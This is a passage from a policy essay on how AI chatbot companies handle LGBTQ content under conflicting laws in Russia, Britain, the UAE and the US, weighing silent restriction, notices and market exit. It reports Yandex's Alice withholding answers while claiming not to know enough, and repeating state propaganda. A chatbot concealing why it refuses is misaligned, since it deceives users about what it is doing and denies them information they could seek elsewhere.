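Some developers in Muslim-majority countries advertise their values. The Saudi company Humain launched an Arabic chatbot in August 2025 and presented it as rooted in Islamic culture. In the same month, the Malaysian company Zetrix AI introduced NurAI, which it described as aligned with Islamic law. These marketing descriptions don't show whether either chatbot would write a toast for two women, refuse, or lecture the user who asked for it.

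Advertising a religious outlook has an advantage over a hidden filter because people who choose the service know roughly what they are getting. A Muslim family in Kuala Lumpur may want a service with that outlook. But advertising it wouldn't settle the legal question if the company also sold the service in Britain, where the Christian hotel owners in *Bull v Hall* lost their case even though they were open about their convictions.

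### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States government has used its purchasing to try to influence AI output about gender. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI and lists "transgenderism" among the concepts it criticizes.

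The order is not an LGBTQ content ban. It doesn't forbid anyone to portray a transgender person, and a company that ignores it can still operate but loses federal customers. Under the order, developers shouldn't intentionally build ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A federal employee who asked for a warm retirement speech for a transgender colleague, for example, would be requesting that tone herself.

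The risk of a vague standard is that a developer who wants to keep a government contract may decide the easiest way to look neutral is to have its model say less about transgender people to everyone, because maintaining a separate model for agencies costs money. Russian publishers reacted similarly to much harsher penalties. An American company is in a stronger position because it can give up the contract or challenge the government in court.

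One of the order's examples of bias is a model that said a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec contains almost the same question and gives "Yes" as the correct answer, meaning that the misgendering would be acceptable. This suggests that a company can satisfy this part of the order without refusing to write about transgender people, though the overlap doesn't prove that the order influenced OpenAI.

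In December 2025 the White House's budget office issued guidance that turned the two principles into contract terms and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The American and Russian schemes both attach conditions to public money, but the American order is aimed at judgments that users didn't request, while the Russian check would compare a model's answers with state-approved ones.

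### Promises and observed conduct

The table separates what companies and governments have done from what they have announced. The entry for Alice comes from T-invariant's findings in the previous section.

| Provider | Market | Measure | Disclosure to users | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character Technologies | Russia | Court fined it 7.5 million roubles in April 2026 | No known notice | Observed: strong on the fine, weak on the content |
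| Yandex (Alice) | Russia | Withholds answers about a novel with a same-sex romance | Claims not to know enough | Observed: moderate, from one outside investigation |
| OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Russia | Services inaccessible from Russian addresses | Users can see that they have no access | Observed: strong on access, weak on any link to the ban |
| Sovereign and national model developers | Russia | Values check planned from March 2027 | Tests published at most yearly | Announced: strong on the draft rules, none on results |
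| OpenAI with G42 | UAE government | Version with local dialect and possible restrictions | Outside the consumer promise | Announced: moderate, from one news report |
| OpenAI (global ChatGPT) | UAE public | Adapts answers to local law | Promises a notice and a reason | Promise: strong on the policy, weak on its use for LGBTQ content |
| Anthropic | Wherever businesses use Claude | Bars illegal discrimination against users | Promises to say what it can't help with | Promise: strong on the policy, none on behaviour |
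| X and xAI (Grok) | Countries where the images are illegal | Blocks sexualised images of real people | Public announcement | Announced: moderate, and not about LGBTQ content |
| Chinese developers | China | Must refuse some test questions and answer others | Standard is public | Published rule: strong, but indirect on LGBTQ content |
| Suppliers of language models | US federal agencies | Must meet "ideological neutrality" terms | Order is public | Published rule: strong, with little known about its effect on answers |

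## Ways to operate where the laws conflict

A London company with users in both Britain and Russia has several options. It can keep one global standard, writing the toast for Anna and Petra wherever they live, and accept the legal risk in Russia. It can restrict LGBTQ content for users in Russia, with or without telling them. It can leave Russia. It could also refuse to write toasts for anyone, which would probably comply with both countries' laws.

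The table compares the four courses by the same tests. The entries in its last column are based on the view that the ban is a wrong, as the European Court of Human Rights has held, so a supporter of the ban would fill in that column differently.

| Course | Lawful in both countries? | Does the ban stay inside Russia? | What LGBTQ users in Russia lose | The company's part in the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
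| One global standard | No, it breaks Russian law | The company applies no ban | Nothing at first, but the whole service if Russia blocks it | None in the ban, though it may expose users to punishment |
| Silent restriction | Probably | Yes, if location triggers it reliably | Answers, and the knowledge that someone is withholding them | Enforces the ban and hides it |
| Restriction with a notice | Probably, unless Russia treats the notice as propaganda | Yes, if location triggers it reliably | Answers, and perhaps some safety | Enforces the ban openly |
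| Leaving | Yes | Yes | The whole service | None in the ban, but it abandons its users |

### Answering everyone and accepting the risk

A company that allows LGBTQ content under one global standard breaks Russian law when its chatbot writes a mother in Moscow a favorable story about two princes in love. The consequences depend mainly on whether the company has staff or assets in Russia. If it has neither, it may be able to leave a fine unpaid, because courts in other countries generally don't enforce a foreign state's penal fines.

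Russia can still block the service. The Global Network Initiative's *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts*, a statement by an alliance of technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups, accepts that governments may block companies that apply the alliance's principles. If that happens, the mother loses as much as if the company had left, but she will have had access to her story until then, and the government will have had to block the service itself.

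Companies with staff in Russia have to weigh the risk to those employees before defying a ban. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed an opposition voting app from their Russian stores after the authorities reportedly threatened to prosecute local employees. If executives in California accepted that legal risk, an employee in Moscow would serve any sentence. *The GNI Principles*, from the Global Network Initiative, commit member companies to always seek the safety and liberty of staff who may be at risk. A company that plans to defy a ban should therefore have nobody in the country whom the police can arrest for it.

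Users also face legal risk. If the mother posts the story about two princes on VKontakte, she may commit the propaganda offence herself, and nothing in the story would warn her. A company that answers everyone should at least tell users in Russia that sharing the text could be illegal.

### Keeping a ban inside its borders

If the company restricts content in Russia, it needs to keep the restriction from applying to users in Leeds. Two European judgments from 2019 address how far one jurisdiction's rule may apply worldwide, although neither concerned LGBTQ content.

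EU law lets people ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. Google granted such requests but refused to remove the links from every national version of its search engine, so the French data protection authority fined it €100,000. Google objected that worldwide removal would disregard the principle that states shouldn't interfere in each other's affairs.

In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law did not require Google to remove links from its search results worldwide. The court accepted that worldwide removal would protect the person concerned most fully, and that the EU could legislate for it. But many other states do not recognise a right to have such links removed or take a different approach to it, and the balance between privacy and freedom of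 information varies around the world. The EU legislature had not chosen to impose its own balance on other states, so Google had to remove the links only from the versions of its search engine for EU member states.

Google also had to "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" users in the EU from reaching the links through a search on the person's name. That standard is useful to an AI provider because a location check that stops most users can meet it, even if a determined student gets round the check with a VPN.

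However, the judges added that EU law does not prohibit worldwide removal either, and that a national authority may order it after weighing the rights involved. Nine days later, the Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar position in *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019). A Facebook user had posted a defamatory comment about an Austrian Green politician. A Vienna court ordered Facebook to stop spreading it, and Facebook blocked the comment only in Austria. The Court of Justice held that the EU's directive on electronic commerce sets no territorial limit on such orders, so a national court may order worldwide removal if it takes due account of international law.

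Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General in both cases, had recommended more caution. In the Facebook case he argued that proportionality and respect for other states should limit a worldwide order to what is needed to protect the injured person, according to The IPKat (2019), a legal blog. Chambers' *ECJ confirms territorial limitations of the right to be forgotten* reports his warning in the Google case that less democratic regimes might use worldwide removal as a precedent for censoring the web. That warning applies directly to the Russian ban, because a court in Moscow can claim the power to decide what people read in Toronto if a court in Vienna has it.

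The provider can reasonably reply that defamation law and content bans protect different things. A lie about a politician can damage her at home even when people read it abroad, so a court might want it removed worldwide. Russia's ban is supposed to protect people in Russia, and a toast that Anna reads aloud in Toronto doesn't affect a child in Moscow. The case for worldwide effect is therefore much weaker for a content ban than for defamation. A Russian judge doesn't have to accept this reasoning, but has little means of enforcing a worldwide order if the company has nothing in Russia to seize.

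The Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines*, the alliance's rules for members, describe how to resist government demands before a dispute gets that far. Under the guidelines, companies should interpret a government's jurisdiction narrowly and ask for written demands that give the legal basis and the responsible official's name. Where appropriate, they should also seek clarification or go to court. If Roskomnadzor told the London company to remove "LGBT propaganda", the company could ask which answers the demand covered and apply it only to users in Russia.

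The Facebook judgment also supports asking for a narrow order. Under it, a court can order a host to remove content equivalent to an illegal post only if the order is specific enough that the host doesn't have to assess the content independently. An order against anything that makes same-sex relationships "attractive" would fail that test, because somebody would have to judge every story. The test doesn't bind Russian authorities, but the company can reasonably cite it when asking them for a more precise order.

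A restriction confined to Russia would probably not breach British equality law, which mainly covers services in Britain. But location checks make mistakes, so some legal risk would remain there. An employee in Leeds whose office connection runs through Moscow could lose her toast, and she would have much the same claim as Anna. The company could let her correct her location with evidence such as a British payment card. Triggering the restriction by language would cause many more such errors, so a company that wants to stay lawful at home shouldn't do it.

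### What it means to honour human rights

Keeping the restriction inside Russia protects Anna in Leeds but not a gay teenager in Kazan. The main standard for companies in this position is Principle 23 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed that June. The principles are guidance, not a treaty.

Under *Guiding Principle 23*, as reproduced by Global NAPs, companies should comply with all applicable laws and respect internationally recognised human rights wherever they operate. When they face conflicting requirements, they should "seek ways to honour the principles" of those rights. They should also treat the risk of contributing to gross human rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance in every country.

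The Global Network Initiative asks slightly more of its members. When a national law falls short of international standards, they should minimise the harm it does, honour human rights "to the greatest extent possible" and be able to show what they did. Independent assessors review each member every two years, but the Initiative keeps the individual assessments confidential, so users can't find out how their own provider did.

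In *Fedotova v. Russian Federation* (2012), the UN Human Rights Committee rejected the argument that a regional ban on LGBTQ content was a permissible limit on expression to protect public morals. A court had fined Irina Fedotova under Ryazan's ban for displaying posters near a school, one of which declared that homosexuality was normal. The committee found that Russia had violated her freedom of expression, read together with the ban on discrimination. Other governments with such bans may also deny that there is any conflict, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights permits limits necessary to protect public morals. A company that treats the Russian law as falling short of international standards can cite the committee's decision in support.

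Reuters Events calls Principle 23 a partial answer to what the company should do next, because a company often can't obey the law and respect the right at the same time. BIICL, a London institute for international law, lists possible responses: complying in an alternative way, challenging the law in court, delaying, "responsible non-compliance" and leaving.

These responses can suit different requests in the same country. When the fifteen-year-old asks how he and his boyfriend can protect themselves, the chatbot can comply in an alternative way by organising the advice by sexual practice. If the authorities say that even this is illegal, the company could refuse to comply and accept the fines, because an infection may harm him for life. It might still withhold the story about two princes. If no official has complained about a novel, the company could wait for a written order before blocking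 it. Russian publishers often did the opposite and withdrew books that no court had banned.

A company can also honour the principles by restricting no more than the law requires. The Global Network Initiative tells members not to sign voluntary agreements that require them to limit users' expression in ways its principles don't allow. A contract to build a chatbot for a government could easily become such an agreement if the ministry wants the chatbot to avoid subjects that the law doesn't restrict.

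"The greatest extent possible" is a weak standard because it sets no minimum. A company that withholds everything the law mentions can always claim that nothing more was possible. The third part of Principle 23 sets a minimum for the worst cases. Under it, the company should refuse to help the police officer with the confiscated phone, even if local law orders it to. Withholding a bedtime story is unlikely to count as a gross abuse, so the principle leaves that decision largely to the company.

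### Amazon in the United Arab Emirates

Amazon had to make such a decision when the Emirati government demanded the restrictions The New York Times reported in June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon restricts LGBT product sales in UAE after government pressure*, citing the Times, reports that the government gave Amazon's local operation until Friday to comply or face penalties, and that Amazon acted on the Monday. Xtra Magazine's *Amazon is restricting LGBTQ+ search results in this Middle Eastern country* dates the decision to 27 June and notes that the potential penalties were unknown.

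Amazon hid the results for more than 150 search terms on its Emirati site, including "pride" and "transgender flag". This presumably also affected customers looking for unrelated products, such as *Pride and Prejudice*, if they searched only for "pride". Engadget's *Amazon blocks listings for LGBTQ+ products in the United Arab Emirates* reports that the company also removed individual products.

Amazon didn't deny any of this. It told the BBC that the rights of LGBTQ+ people "must be protected", according to City AM's *Amazon restricts LGBTQ+ search results in UAE following government pressure*. It also said it "must comply with the local laws and regulations", Middle East Eye's *Amazon restricts LGBTQ goods in United Arab Emirates* reports.

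Amazon chose the silent restriction. Emirati customers lost access to books, flags and chest binders and got no explanation. Amazon probably stayed within the law everywhere, since it changed its Emirati site but not what customers in London could buy. The press accounts mention no attempt to narrow the list or contest the demand, and Amazon complied four days before the deadline. Principle 23 requires more effort than that, though Amazon may have negotiated in private.

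Later evidence suggests that Amazon's silence extended well beyond those search terms. Citizen Lab's *Banned Books* (2024), a University of Toronto study, examined which products Amazon's American site would not ship abroad. To distinguish products that Amazon blocked from those that no seller would send, the researchers set their delivery location to Saudi Arabia, for example, and opened a page listing sellers who had the item in stock and would ship it there. They then tried to add every offer to the shopping cart. If Amazon rejected all of them, and did so again a week later, they counted the product as restricted.

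Citizen Lab's "Banned Books: Analysis of Censorship on Amazon.com" identified 17,050 products that Amazon would not ship to at least one region. Many were ordinary regulated goods such as car seats and wireless equipment, but the largest category was books, often on LGBTIQ subjects, the occult, erotica or Christianity. Amazon blocked more than 1.1 per cent of the books in the sample from at least one of the affected regions, mostly in the Middle East. It sometimes told customers that a restricted item was temporarily out of stock.

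The blocking was also careless. It caught Nietzsche's *The Gay Science*, "rainbow" Mentos and books about breast cancer. Citizen Lab identified three major blocklists for many more than three countries, so some countries shared a list. A reader may therefore lose access to a book because a neighbouring government objects to it, even though Amazon could have limited the restriction to that government's country.

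The tests began in April 2023, so they can't show whether the Emirati demand of 2022 caused any of these blocks. They do show how hard it is for outsiders to check for restrictions that a company doesn't disclose. Researchers had to use a flaw in Amazon's website to discover the blocks, which Amazon could have disclosed to every customer in a sentence on the product page.

### Telling the user

The Global Network Initiative asks members to give users "clear, prominent and timely notice" when a government restriction blocks content, and to state the reason and the authority responsible. OpenAI has promised something similar for ChatGPT. A notice prompts the fifteen-year-old in Kazan to look elsewhere and places the responsibility on the government that made the law. It also lets journalists count refusals and ask why there are so many.

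But a notice can harm the person who reads it. A teenager told that his request violates the law, as in the message Albergotti imagined, may become too frightened to ask about HIV as well. If he shares a phone with his father, the notice may reveal what he asked, and his father may be more dangerous to him than the police.

The notice could become evidence against the user if Russia's law on deliberate searches for extremist material covers LGBTQ content. A user who asks one question can say he didn't know the subject was forbidden. If the chatbot tells him it is and he rephrases the question, a prosecutor can use the conversation to argue that the second search was deliberate. In that situation, a vague refusal protects him better than one that explains the ban.

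Someone who favours silence for this reason has to explain why the company keeps the conversation. The teenager's question identifies him with or without a notice, so deleting chats quickly protects him more than leaving out the notice does. The Global Network Initiative separately tells members to assess the human rights risks of storing personal data. If local law requires the company to keep chats, the company can't protect him this way, and the argument for a less specific notice is stronger.

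A company can reduce the conflict by telling all users about the legal limits in advance instead of in individual refusals. In Russia, it could show everyone who first opens the chatbot a statement that the law limits what the service can write about same-sex relationships, gender transition and childlessness. If the service has a million users there and 20,000 of them ask about same-sex relationships, tagging each refusal produces a list of those 20,000 people. The opening statement appears in all million accounts, so it identifies no one. When the chatbot later refuses a question, it can say only that it can't answer here and refer the user to the statement.

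This arrangement tells the user less than a specific notice would, because he has to connect the refusal with something he read weeks earlier. It also falls short of OpenAI's promise to include a notice in each response. The specific notice is better in countries where asking is safe, but the general one seems safer where the police read people's chats, as long as the chatbot never lies about why it refused. A company that can't post even the general statement has a stronger reason to leave the country.

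### Leaving the market

A company that leaves Russia no longer has to refuse the mother her story. It also stops holding new conversations that the police could demand, and no longer has employees there whom they could arrest. Its name is no longer on a censored product that users might mistake for the ordinary one. Some of its staff may also be gay and unwilling to build a filter against people like them, a reason to leave that is easy to overlook when weighing only the benefits to users.

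The objection is that the mother still needs a chatbot and may turn to Alice, which has concealed the reason for its refusals and repeated state propaganda in Russian. A foreign company that withheld the story, told her it was doing so, and gave accurate health advice would serve her better. Some members of the Global Network Initiative have similarly argued that in the long run they can respect human rights more effectively by staying in difficult countries than by leaving. They may be right, but their view deserves some suspicion because companies also earn money by staying.

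Nobody appears to have measured what happens to users when a chatbot company leaves a country, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a hundred people in Kazan have a question about same-sex relationships. Thirty use a VPN and get a full answer from the foreign version whether or not the company offers a Russian one. If the company stays, its restricted but honest Russian version helps half of the other seventy, or thirty-five, so sixty-five people get useful answers in total. If it leaves, those seventy use the domestic model, which helps a tenth of them, or seven, so thirty-seven do.

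Leaving could give more people a useful answer than staying if a convenient legal version persuaded people to give up their VPNs. With sixty VPN users at the start, sixty-four people would get a useful answer if the company left, but only fifty would if it stayed and all sixty switched to the restricted version. Albergotti points out that users in countries with strict censorship may also turn to open-source models that run on their own devices without restrictions. A programmer in Kazan could probably install one, but a fifteen-year-old with an old phone might find only the domestic app.

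The argument that somebody worse will take the company's place has a more serious weakness. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought it far from obvious that George should accept, because it matters to a person which acts are his own. A company isn't a person, but this argument would let it justify almost anything, including identifying gay people for the police on the ground that a domestic firm would identify more of them.

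A company that stays therefore needs to decide in advance what would make it leave. It could reasonably tolerate an order to withhold LGBTQ stories if it could still give health advice and tell users what it was withholding. It should leave if the government requires it to turn in users who ask about LGBTQ topics, call them diseased, or lie to a teenager about HIV. Users are then safer without the service, even if the domestic model does the same things.

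Some of the harm also depends on how the company leaves. The Global Network Initiative lists both entering and leaving a market among the situations that call for a human rights impact assessment. A company that leaves Russia could give its users a few weeks to save what they need and then delete their chats, so the police can't later obtain a record of who asked about same-sex relationships.
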